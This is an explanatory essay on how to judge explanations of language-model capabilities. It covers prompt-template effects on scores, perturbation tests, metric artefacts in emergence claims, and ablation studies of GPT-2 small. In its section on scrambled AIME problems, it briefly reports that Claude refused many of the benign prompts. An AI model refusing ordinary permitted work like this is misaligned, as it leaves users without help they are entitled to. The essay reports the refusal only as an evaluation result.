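# When to accept an explanation of a model's capability, and how independent its tests are

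## What is being explained when we ask why a model has a capability?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers train the model by adjusting its weights, which are billions of numbers, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Many such models can solve problems from school mathematics competitions, even though nobody writes the rules of algebra into them. Researchers have proposed different explanations for this: that the training text contained many worked solutions, that a later stage of training rewarded right answers, or that an identifiable group of components inside the network does the calculating. Developers act on these explanations, so one who thinks the worked solutions are responsible will buy more of them.

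Before judging an explanation of a model's capability, we need to know whether the model has the capability and which question is being asked. "The model can solve competition problems" is a conclusion from tests, which can miss a capability the model has or suggest one it lacks. "Why can it?" combines several questions that have separate answers.

### Models and benchmarks

A language model computes in layers. Each layer takes a long list of numbers from the layer below, transforms it and passes the result up. These numbers, called activations, change with the input, while the model's weights stay the same. Layers typically contain several attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. For example, they can make a quantity from the first line of a problem available when the model produces the last line of its answer.

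Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. It produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not necessarily at answering questions. Fine-tuning is further, shorter training on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. In mathematics, the checker can compare the final answer with the correct one.

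A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. MATH500 has 500 competition-style problems, and AIME 2024 has 30 harder ones from an American invitational exam. An evaluation suite is a set of benchmarks run and reported together. The harness is the software that turns each question into a prompt, runs the model, finds the answer in the output and scores it.

### Score, performance and capability

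Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model from Alibaba with about seven billion weights. It is small and old by the standards of 2026, but its weights are public, and it has been used in much of the debate about where mathematical ability comes from. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the MATH500 problems to this model and a smaller one from the same family in four ways: in the "R1 template", which sets up a conversation with an assistant that thinks before it answers; in Qwen's own chat template, which asks for step-by-step reasoning; after four worked examples; and with nothing added.

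| How the question reached the model | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, % correct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen chat template | 33.0 | 50.6 |
| Four worked examples first | 50.4 | 61.6 |
| Bare question | 61.8 | 69.0 |

The same weights produced every result in the right-hand column. An evaluator who used only the R1 template would have concluded that the larger model could not do mathematics and that the smaller one was better at it. Other prompts can also raise the score above 69.0. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that the 7B model's score rose from 51.0 to 75.4 percent when the prompt included a single worked example, again with no change to the weights.

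It helps to distinguish a model's score, performance and capability. A score is the result of one test. Performance is how the model does on a kind of problem under a given prompt and settings, and the score is a noisy measure of it. For example, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports a score of 28.7 percent, plus or minus 4.8, for one small reasoning model on AIME 2024. That much noise is unsurprising when each problem is worth more than three percentage points. A capability is what a model can do across a range of inputs under stated conditions.

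Getting from the score to the capability takes assumptions. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, trace the usual practice of averaging over questions to classical test theory, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error that has mean zero and does not depend on ability. They argue that language models break this assumption, and write a more realistic version for each question *i*:

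φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here φᵢ is the observed result, θᵢ the underlying capability on that question, and εᵢ the random error. The terms between θᵢ and εᵢ are systematic shifts from the phrasing of the question (s), settings such as the randomness of sampling (r), and context such as a system prompt (g). A longer test shrinks the random error but doesn't remove the shift from a template that wraps every question in the same way, so 5,000 problems inside the R1 template could have given the same score of zero.

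*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives the fullest treatment of the philosophical question in its title. Roughly, a model can do a task if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The word is in quotation marks because the account is neutral on whether a model has a will or any mental life. More precisely, there must be some set of background conditions (such as the prompt, the sampling procedure, and even the way text is split into tokens) under which, reliably across questions, the model's output is correct whenever the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task.

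The clause about trying excludes coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but it is no evidence of addition. Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural check: the output should change when someone alters the problem (24 in place of 23) and stay the same when someone alters only the wording ("plus" for the sign). The instructed model fails because it still outputs 57. A memorised answer can fail too, once the problem differs from the one in the training data. Memorisation is a concern in the running example because *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 models could answer some benchmark problems from only part of the question. Even a score of 69.0 is therefore not enough by itself to establish a capability with unseen problems.

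A low score is even weaker evidence, because the definition requires only one favourable set of conditions, and an evaluator who denies the capability has to rule out all of them. The zero under the R1 template shows only how that model performs with that template. Sometimes the obstacle is as trivial as the format of the reply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a base model that cannot answer a test in the required form may still show the competence in the probabilities it assigns to alternative completions. A claim that a model lacks a capability is therefore only as strong as the search for conditions that would reveal it. Harding and Sharadin suggest that a little fine-tuning can replace part of this search, because if very little extra training brings a capability out, the original model probably had it.

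Harding and Sharadin acknowledge several weaknesses in their account. A purely behavioural test cannot distinguish two capabilities that produce the same behaviour under all conditions. And if fine-tuning stopped a model from ever attempting some harmful task under any prompt, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, although most people would say it had lost the ability. For that case, they amend the account to require that some action practically available to the model would lead to the result.

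Other papers define a capability differently. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines it as a stable pattern of performance across structured conditions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) follows the tradition of psychological testing and treats it as a latent property that explains and predicts success across tasks. The choice of definition affects what an explanation can be. Saying that a model solves certain problems "because it is good at algebra" only redescribes the results if the capability is the pattern of performance, but it makes a claim that could be false if the capability is a latent property. Defining a capability as what a model can do under stated conditions leaves the cause open, as an inquiry into causes should at the start.

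### Origin, mechanism and contrast

Suppose the capability is real. Someone who asks why Qwen2.5-Math-7B has it may want to know what in training produced it (an origin explanation), what inside the network carries it out (a mechanistic explanation), or why this model has it and another does not (a contrast).

The Qwen2.5 base models answered every question when no template was present, which is odd for models that are supposed only to continue text. Alibaba is known to have used question-and-answer pairs in pre-training, so Liu and colleagues hypothesise that the behaviour comes from training on passages that joined questions with their answers. They did not test this. Even if the hypothesis is true, it does not identify which layers or heads the model uses to factor a polynomial. Similarly, a complete wiring diagram of the parts that factor polynomials would be compatible with more than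 one training history.

A contrast question asks why two models differ, so its answer leaves out whatever they share. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) asks why reinforcement learning on Countdown, a number puzzle, improved Qwen-2.5-3B dramatically but improved Llama-3.2-3B, a model of similar size from Meta, far less. The proposed explanation is a set of habits that Qwen showed from the start, especially checking its results and backing out of dead ends. The experimenters then gave Llama those habits through a small amount of fine-tuning, and its gains under reinforcement learning rose substantially. Further training on text selected for the same habits brought it to a level comparable with Qwen's. These results are good evidence about why the two models differed, but they do not explain how Qwen acquired the habits, which components carry them out, or why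 either model can do arithmetic.

The explanation of a single model's capability can depend on what the model is compared with. If we compare a model after reinforcement learning with its own base version, reinforcement learning is the obvious explanation of the higher score. But it looks like a poor explanation of why the model can solve competition problems at all. Liu and colleagues found that every base model they tested could already solve some of the problems, in the sense that at least one of eight attempts was correct. They point out that reinforcement learning depends on this, because a model that never produces a correct attempt receives no reward, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

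### Three levels of causal question

These are all causal questions. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims about the insides of language models, illustrates the levels with refusal, where a model declines a harmful request.

At the level of association, a researcher records the activations at one layer for many prompts, some of which the model refuses and some of which it answers, and tests whether knowing the activations h changes the probability of refusal y, written p(y | h) ≠ p(y). If it does, the researcher can claim that refusal is readable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may encode something else, such as the mention of a weapon in the prompt, that affects both the activations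 and the refusal.

In an intervention, the researcher sets the activations h to a chosen value h̃, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and compares the resulting refusal rate, p(y | do(h := h̃)), with the ordinary rate. The "do" means that the researcher set the value rather than just observing it. If the rates differ, then a change at this point changes refusal under the conditions of the test. The difference does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, since other pathways may be able to produce the same effect, or that the effect will hold under a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals). In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the edit may be sufficient for the change without the component being necessary for the behaviour.

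A counterfactual question concerns one case, such as what change in the activations would have made the model refuse a prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded. A sound answer covers only that run of the network, and extending it to other inputs requires a model of how the relevant variables depend on one another. An experimenter can run the same prompt twice, with and without an edit, which a doctor cannot do with a patient, but this may not be enough to answer the question. A counterfactual also requires a statement of what stays fixed while the one thing changes, and Joshi and colleagues list as an open problem when copying activations between runs meets that requirement.

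Evidence at one level is not enough to support a claim at the next. In the mathematics example, the finding that Qwen and Llama differ both in their habits and in how much they gain from reinforcement learning is an association, and the two models also differ in many other ways. Fine-tuning the habits into Llama is an intervention. "If Alibaba had left out the question-and-answer text, this model would not have solved these problems" is a counterfactual about one training run, and neither the association nor the intervention establishes it. Published papers have a similar problem. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supported, though they allow that verbs such as "encodes" may just be the field's convention. They recommend that papers state exactly what quantity they estimate.

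### Accepting an explanation for a purpose

Even at the right level, several explanations usually fit the evidence equally well. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up won't tell them apart, but a magnet will. Similarly, a test that hasn't been tried yet might distinguish between explanations of a capability that fit all the current evidence, so acceptance has to be provisional.

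Whether an explanation is adequate also depends on its use. A team that maintains a harness can accept "this model scores badly inside the R1 template" and act on it without knowing why. A team choosing data for its next model needs to know why. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about descriptions of a model's internal representations. A description that is good enough for sorting inputs into two classes can be too coarse for editing a single piece of knowledge, which requires the individual elements. Capability claims also vary with use. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who has memorised which vases in a collection are forgeries. He can work well for an auctioneer who handles only those vases, but he cannot detect forgeries in general.

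Some interpretability researchers conclude that an explanation of a model's internals should be judged only by its usefulness. They choose a practical task as a proxy for the real goal and keep whatever explanation helps with that task. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the proxy is informative only to the extent that it rules out other explanations that would do equally well on the proxy but fail at the real goal. For example, an explanation of Qwen2.5-Math-7B might predict its MATH500 results because it captures how the model solves problems, or because it captures which problems the model has already seen. The difference hardly matters for forecasting the next MATH500 score, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to give the model a new problem.

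## What can behaviour alone show about the cause?

An evaluator who cannot see inside a model can still learn a good deal about the cause of a high score by choosing further test questions. Behavioural evidence comes from inputs and outputs alone, and a benchmark score is a weak form of it because several causes can raise a score. The model may recall an answer from its training text. It may respond to a surface cue, such as a word that usually goes with addition. It may have learned only the format the scorer accepts, which can lift a score from zero to the level of guessing. Or it may carry out a general procedure that works on any problem of the kind being tested.

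To choose between these explanations, an evaluator needs discriminating inputs, meaning inputs on which the explanations predict different outputs.

### Building inputs that separate the rivals

Suppose a model gives the right answer, 18, to this problem: "Maya picks 12 apples on Monday and 6 on Tuesday. How many apples does she have altogether?" The table shows what each explanation predicts when the problem changes.

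| Change to the problem | Correct answer | Recall of the original | Cue: "altogether" means add every number | Answer format only | General procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya and apples become Omar and shells | 18 | 18, if recall survives rewording | 18 | Any whole number | 18 |
| 12 and 6 become 15 and 9 | 24 | 18 | 24 | Any whole number | 24 |
| Added: "5 of the apples are green" | 18 | 18 | 23 | Any whole number | 18 |
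| Added: on Wednesday she picks 4 and gives away 3 | 19 | 18 | 25 | Any whole number | 19 |

Changing the names in a word problem does little to show whether a model recalls the answer, follows a cue to add every number, or uses the general procedure. Changing the numbers reveals recall, and adding an irrelevant clause reveals reliance on the cue, but neither change reveals both. Making both changes distinguishes all three explanations. If the new problem adds 9 apples to 15 and mentions that 5 of them are green, a model that recalls the original answer would give 18, one that adds every number would give 29, and one that uses the general procedure would give 24.

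Results on longer problems need careful interpretation, because a model that follows a general procedure can still make mistakes at individual steps. If it gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it will solve about 90 percent of two-step problems but only 66 percent of eight-step problems. A gradual decline in accuracy with length is therefore compatible with a general procedure, though a sharp drop in accuracy just beyond the lengths seen in training is much harder to reconcile with one.

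In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At every width tested, single-layer networks were perfect at the lengths they had trained on but failed on the longer sums, so a benchmark that stopped at 35 digits would have missed the failure.

The same paper has a good example of learned format. Zhao and colleagues took a small general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They did this 80 times for each mixture, with different random values each time. When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the text, most of the models scored close to zero because they did not reply with one of the options.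 At 10 percent, one group of models remained near zero while another scored 25 percent or more. Random guessing gives 25 percent, so not all of the difference between the groups was a difference in knowledge.

### Perturbation studies

A perturbation study applies such changes across a whole benchmark. GSM-Symbolic did much to popularise the method in 2024, using variants of GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version that changes only the numbers.

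Their software takes a problem that a model has already solved and writes out the calculation in symbols. It works out which values each quantity can take, picks new ones, and recomputes the correct answer from the symbols. A language model plans the edits to the text, ordinary code applies them, and checks discard faulty variants. The solution steps stay the same, and the numbers stay small so that difficult arithmetic does not cause failures.

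Barker and colleagues tested three models with 31 to 120 billion weights. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by between 12.16 and 25.82 percentage points. On MAWPS and MultiArith, whose problems are shorter and more regular, most results stayed near or above 98 percent.

Changing the numbers in GSM8K problems should have made the models fail almost everywhere if they had only been recalling answers, and should have made no difference if they had been following a general procedure without error. The result was somewhere in between, which fits at least two explanations: the models recall some answers and work out the rest, or they work out all of them and sometimes slip. The average drop can't distinguish these, but giving each problem ten different sets of numbers could. The models should fail the same problems nearly every time if they are recalling some answers, whereas slips should be scattered, with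 more of them on problems that have more steps.

Starting from solved problems also tends to exaggerate the drop. A model gets some problems right by luck and would miss a few of them on a second attempt even with the text unchanged, so a fair comparison includes a rerun of the originals. A similar issue arises with flips, pairs in which the model answers the original correctly and the reworded version incorrectly. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts these across 677 pairs of GSM8K problems. It removes the randomness of sampling by always taking the most probable token, but rewording can still tip a borderline problem either way, so the number of pairs that change from wrong to right is needed as a baseline.

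Some models are much less fragile. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 lost only 1.3 percentage points on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems when it reasoned step by step in words. This is good evidence that it wasn't recalling the exact original problems, but weaker evidence that it wasn't relying on surface cues, because a word like "altogether" can remain when the names and numbers change.

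Adding irrelevant clauses is a better test of whether a model relies on cues. *Catch Me If You Can* (2025) reports that, of the changes it tried on smaller reasoning models, inserting distractors reduced accuracy the most, while shuffling the tokens reduced it only slightly. Reliance on cues would produce this pattern, but difficulty with longer text might too. Adding a clause of the same length with no number in it would help distinguish these explanations.

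It is easy to run a perturbation study with competition problems and learn little about causes. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled AIME problems in 13 reversible ways, such as reversing the letters of each word or interleaving two problems, and told the models how to undo each scramble. Leading proprietary models were largely unaffected, except that Claude refused many of the prompts. Averaged across the scrambles, models with public weights lost up to 54 percent of their accuracy.

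Neither result shows much about how the models solve AIME problems. A model that unscrambles the text recovers the original problem, so it can still use any answer it has memorised. A model that fails may be bad at unscrambling, or may have reached the 32,000-token limit, which the scoring treats as a failure. Golikov and colleagues address part of this problem in a second experiment, where they put several ordinary problems in one prompt and score only the last. Accuracy on that last problem fell for every open-weight model they tested, so these models have a weakness unrelated to unscrambling.

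Problems with no solution are more informative about recall. If an edit makes a familiar problem impossible, a model that recalls the answer should still give the old one, while a model that follows a sound procedure should find that there is no solution. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) includes such edits, as well as rewording, renaming and moving a problem to a different subject. It gives examples of edited problems on which leading models lose accuracy, which show that these failures still occur but not how common they are.

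### When the metric creates the puzzle

Sometimes the behaviour that needs explaining comes from the scoring rule. Many benchmarks use exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer has *L* tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability of an exact match is then *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*ᴸ. For an answer of 20 tokens:

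| Accuracy per token | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

The model may have kept improving at the same modest rate as before, even as its exact-match score rose from 12 to 82 percent. The exact-match scores alone therefore don't show that a particular event caused the rise.

This possibility is central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of its examples is arithmetic in GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that came in several sizes. Performance on three-digit addition and subtraction stayed close to zero until the version with 13 billion weights, and four- and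 five-digit problems needed 175 billion.

Wei and colleagues knew that exact match could hide gradual gains. On six tasks, they found that the probability that models assigned to the right answer was already improving at sizes where the benchmark score was still near chance. They considered exact match an incomplete explanation of the jumps, because jumps also appeared in classification tasks, where errors can't accumulate over a long answer.

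Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the metric was responsible in both cases. When they scored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by counting wrong tokens instead of exact matches, the same answers showed smooth improvement with model size. They also generated more test questions and found that the smaller models, which had seemed to score zero, were above chance.

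The usual score for a multiple-choice question is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 if it doesn't. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that the jumps it examined in Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under either exact match or the usual multiple-choice score.

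These experiments show that a metric can create a jump out of smooth improvement, but not that every reported jump arose that way. The formula *p*ᴸ assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false, although the approximation fits the overall pattern. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also objects to the score Schaeffer's team used to search for jumps across BIG-Bench. That score divides the range of results by a typical step between neighbouring model sizes. Four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent have a range of 85 and a typical step of 10, which gives 8.5, below the threshold for emergence, even though most people would call the last step a jump.

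Other replies found jumps in continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by pre-training loss, which measures how badly they predict text. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, with both continuous and discontinuous metrics.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked Pythia, a family of small models, during training. In one task the model had to continue a repeated sequence, and they measured the probability it gave to the single correct next token. This measure is continuous, and because it covers only one token, errors cannot compound across tokens. The probability stayed very low and then rose abruptly between two saved versions of the model.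 The timing varied with the random values at the start of training, and some of the smallest models never learned the task. The evidence is limited because these models have at most 410 million weights, the main analysis uses one prompt per task, and jumps during training are not the same as jumps between model sizes.

Zhao and colleagues connect the two kinds of jump. In their addition experiments, networks of the same size trained on the same data often fell into two groups, only one of which could handle longer sums. The groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error. As the networks grew, the share in the successful group increased gradually. Most studies of scale train one model per size, so they could find a sudden jump at whichever size first happened to produce a successful network. If so, the only good answer to "What changed at 13 billion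 weights?" may be that success had become more likely.

A different objection is that many of the abilities are by-products of in-context learning, where a model infers the task from examples in the prompt. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes this view. Behaviour can help here too, since if the view is right, the abilities should shrink when the prompt contains no examples.

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. They leave open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. GPT-3's arithmetic, however, improves smoothly when scored with a different metric, which removes the main reason to look for a sudden cause.

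### What a benchmark's label covers

Even a sound metric can mislead if the questions don't test the capability the benchmark is named after. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. It includes content validity, which is whether the questions represent the whole capability, and convergent validity, which is whether different tests of the same capability rank models similarly.

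*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that takes a user's description of a capability and retrieves the closest matches from about 70,000 questions in more than 20 benchmark suites. A language model acting as judge rated 86.7 percent of the retrieved questions relevant when the request was for writing functions in Python, but only 10 percent when it was for the programming language Go. A high score for "programming" on these benchmarks may therefore be weak evidence of skill in Go, and an explanation of that score may explain only why the model is good at Python.

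The exact percentages may be inaccurate, because the judge's ratings agreed only weakly to moderately with human annotators' ratings. But a simpler search that matched words showed the same trends, so the gaps are probably not an artefact of the search method.

To test convergent validity, Diddee and colleagues ranked eight models on an established benchmark and again on the questions their tool retrieved for the same capability. They allowed for the disagreement that small samples would produce, and kept only cases where people had judged the retrieved questions at least partly relevant. Some rankings agreed and others reversed. The best models on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism ranked close to last on related questions from HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage. The two sets share a topic but test different abilities. Such a reversal makes it unlikely that one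 explanation of "knowledge of Hinduism" accounts for both sets of scores, though it doesn't show which test is at fault.

### Models that behave alike

No input can distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour under all conditions, a case that Harding and Sharadin concede. For example, one program might add numbers column by column, carrying as it goes, while another converts them to binary, adds them and converts the result back.

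With language models, the usual case is that two models agree on every input anyone has tried. Barez and colleagues note that one may rely on features that generalise and the other on brittle shortcuts. Further testing may find an input on which a shortcut fails. If both procedures always work, a researcher needs to observe and change the models' activations to tell them apart, which is often impossible when a company offers only a model's outputs.

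## What does removing or replacing an internal part show?

Researchers who have a model's weights can change its activations while it runs and see how the output changes. The simplest such experiment is an ablation, which removes an internal part or replaces its activity with an uninformative value. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped solving competition problems when someone ablated ten of its attention heads, those heads might do the mathematics, but they might instead do something the model needs for every task, such as keeping track of word order. The replacement values might also have caused the damage. If the score didn't change, the heads might still do mathematics in normal use, with other heads able to take over when they are removed.

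### An ablation, step by step

The best-known example involves a much simpler capability. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object.

Performance was measured by the logit difference, which is the logit for the right name minus the logit for the wrong one. Logits are the raw scores a model gives to every token before converting them to probabilities. GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

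An ablation of one head then has four steps:

1. Run the model on a sentence and record the logit difference.
2. Run it again, but overwrite the head's output with a replacement value.
3. Let all the later layers compute as usual from the altered activations.
4. Compare the two logit differences, and average over many sentences.

The result of replacing a head's output depends on the replacement value. Three common choices are zero, the head's average output over some set of prompts, and its output on one other prompt. Suppose a head outputs a single number, 6 when the answer is Mary and 4 when it is John, and the later layers have learned to tell these apart. The table shows what those layers receive on a sentence whose answer is Mary.

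| Replacement | Value | What the later layers receive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | The normal signal for Mary |
| Zero | 0 | A value that never occurs in normal use |
| Average | 5 | No information about which name is right |
| Output on a sentence about John | 4 | The normal signal for John |

Setting the head's output to 0 removes the information about the name, but it can also disrupt calculations that have nothing to do with names, because the later layers may rely on the output being around 5. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used averages instead.

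Replacing a part's output with its average over a set of prompts removes information that varies across those prompts and keeps information that is constant, so the choice of prompts determines what the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, such as one that mentions Anna and Tom and then ends with "John gave a drink to". If they had averaged over the original kind of sentence, in which one name always appears twice, the ablated head would still have carried the information that a name was repeated. They also averaged separately for each sentence template to keep information about grammar.

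The third replacement is a form of activation patching, which copies activity from one run of the model into another. It uses a clean prompt, which the model answers correctly, and a corrupted prompt, which is as similar as possible but has a different answer or none. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether the right answer disappears, and copying in the other direction tests whether it comes back.

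Patching can also be limited to particular routes through the network. Wang and colleagues replaced what one head sent directly to the output, or to a chosen group of later heads, and left its other connections unchanged. Working backwards from the output, they found 26 heads that together carry out most of the task. Some detect that a name has appeared before, others steer attention away from that name, and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output.

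### Necessity and sufficiency

If corrupting a head's activity in the clean run stops the model from giving the right answer, the head was necessary under those conditions. If inserting the head's clean activity into the corrupted run restores the right answer, that activity was sufficient, given everything the rest of the network was doing in that run. Neither result implies the other, as two toy cases show.

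In the first case, heads A and B are redundant. Each detects the right name, and the model answers correctly if either signals it. In the second, both heads are required because A identifies the repeated name and B copies the other one. In both cases, the logit difference is 4 when the model works and 0 when it doesn't.

| Experiment | Redundant heads | Jointly required heads |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, nothing removed | 4 | 4 |
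| Remove A | 4 (0% lost) | 0 (100% lost) |
| Remove B | 4 (0% lost) | 0 (100% lost) |
| Remove A and B | 0 (100% lost) | 0 (100% lost) |
| Sum of the two separate losses | 0% | 200% |
| Corrupted run, restore A only | 4 (100% restored) | 0 (0% restored) |
| Corrupted run, restore A and B | 4 (100% restored) | 4 (100% restored) |

Removing one head at a time would suggest that neither redundant head matters and that each jointly required head is responsible for the whole capability. Restoring one head at a time would suggest the opposite in both cases. The percentages for individual heads therefore need not add up to 100, so "this head accounts for 40 percent of the effect" can't be read as the head's share of the capability.

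Removing the heads together reveals the redundancy, but only if the researcher knows which heads to remove. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and current models are far larger.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the case of two redundant parts, A and B, to show that a common test of whole circuits has the same problem. The test ablates everything outside a proposed circuit and checks whether the output stays the same. A alone, B alone, and the two together all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves A and B tied.

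In this example, switching a head on is more informative than switching it off. If a researcher forces A to signal on an input where both heads should be silent, the model gives the wrong output, which would be unexpected if B were the whole circuit. Forcing B to signal has the same effect, and only an explanation that includes both heads predicts both results. In a real network, though, researchers don't usually know in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidate explanations.

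### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found something close to the redundant case in GPT-2 small. When they removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They then repeated their search in the damaged model and found other heads writing the right name to the output. They selected the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers.

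In the undamaged model, four of these eight heads behaved much like name movers, two attended to both names equally, and the other two favoured the wrong name or followed the subject of each clause. Some of the eight changed their behaviour because the name movers were missing. They could do so because the later layers recompute from the altered activations (step 3 of the ablation), so the experiment measures both the loss of the head and any reaction to it.

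When a head is removed, later heads can compensate and hide nearly all of its contribution. Suppose a head normally adds 3.0 to the logit difference, and removing it causes later heads to add an extra 2.8. The logit difference then falls by only 0.2, which measures how much worse the model does without the head. To measure how much the head contributed when the model was working normally, the experimenter can replace only what the head sends directly to the output and hold the other heads at their normal values.

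Wang and colleagues suspected, but didn't test, that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so trains it to work without them. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues called such compensation "the hydra effect" and described it as self-repair. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites their work as an example of a wider problem, in which several pathways are each sufficient for a behaviour, so ablating one of them changes nothing.

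The effect also occurs with MLPs, the blocks in each layer of GPT-2 small that transform the activations at each position separately. The model still did the task well when Wang and colleagues removed any single MLP except the first, but it could not do the task at all when they removed all the later MLPs together. The single removals alone would have suggested that the later MLPs were irrelevant.

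Two heads in the circuit push the output away from the correct name, so interfering with what they send to the output raises the logit difference. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident when it is wrong. A circuit that omitted them could outperform the model it is supposed to explain, which would count against it as an explanation.

### How far the result depends on the ablation

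Wang and colleagues tested their finished circuit by ablating everything outside it. The circuit alone produced 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. This percentage is one measure of faithfulness, or how closely a proposed circuit reproduces the full model's behavior.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with different settings. They list six choices that such a test requires, including the replacement value, whether to ablate at every word position, and whether to replace a head's whole output or only what it sends to particular later parts. Each of the seven earlier studies they compared used a different combination.

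The score was sensitive to these choices. Replacing activations with values from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Ablating at every position, rather than only at those the circuit didn't use, also lowered the score. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised it substantially. Combined with averages and specific positions, this gave a median well above 100 percent, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because that combination best represents what Wang and colleagues had claimed about the circuit. Some other combinations gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name.

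The order of the arithmetic also affected the score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 2 on both. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80 percent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 50 and 200 percent, which average to 125 percent. Wang and colleagues had averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that calculating the percentages first gave substantially higher scores, and that a few individual sentences had percentages in the tens of thousands. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but match it badly on many sentences.

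Part of this sensitivity is legitimate, because different ablations answer different questions. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network that was compiled from a program rather than trained, so they knew its algorithm exactly. At each position in a text, the network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero removes the information and breaks the network, but replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing, because the two values are identical.

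Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether tracking position counts as part of the task. An earlier study treated it as part of the task, but its search algorithms tested connections by substituting values from other inputs, and the algorithms seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adjusted two of the algorithms to test individual connections and matched the reference circuit to the type of ablation. All three algorithms then recovered the circuit perfectly.

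The same reasoning applies to GPT-2 small. Zero ablation suits someone who wants to include the parts that determine that a name should come next, while averages suit someone who takes that as given and wants to know how the model picks the name.

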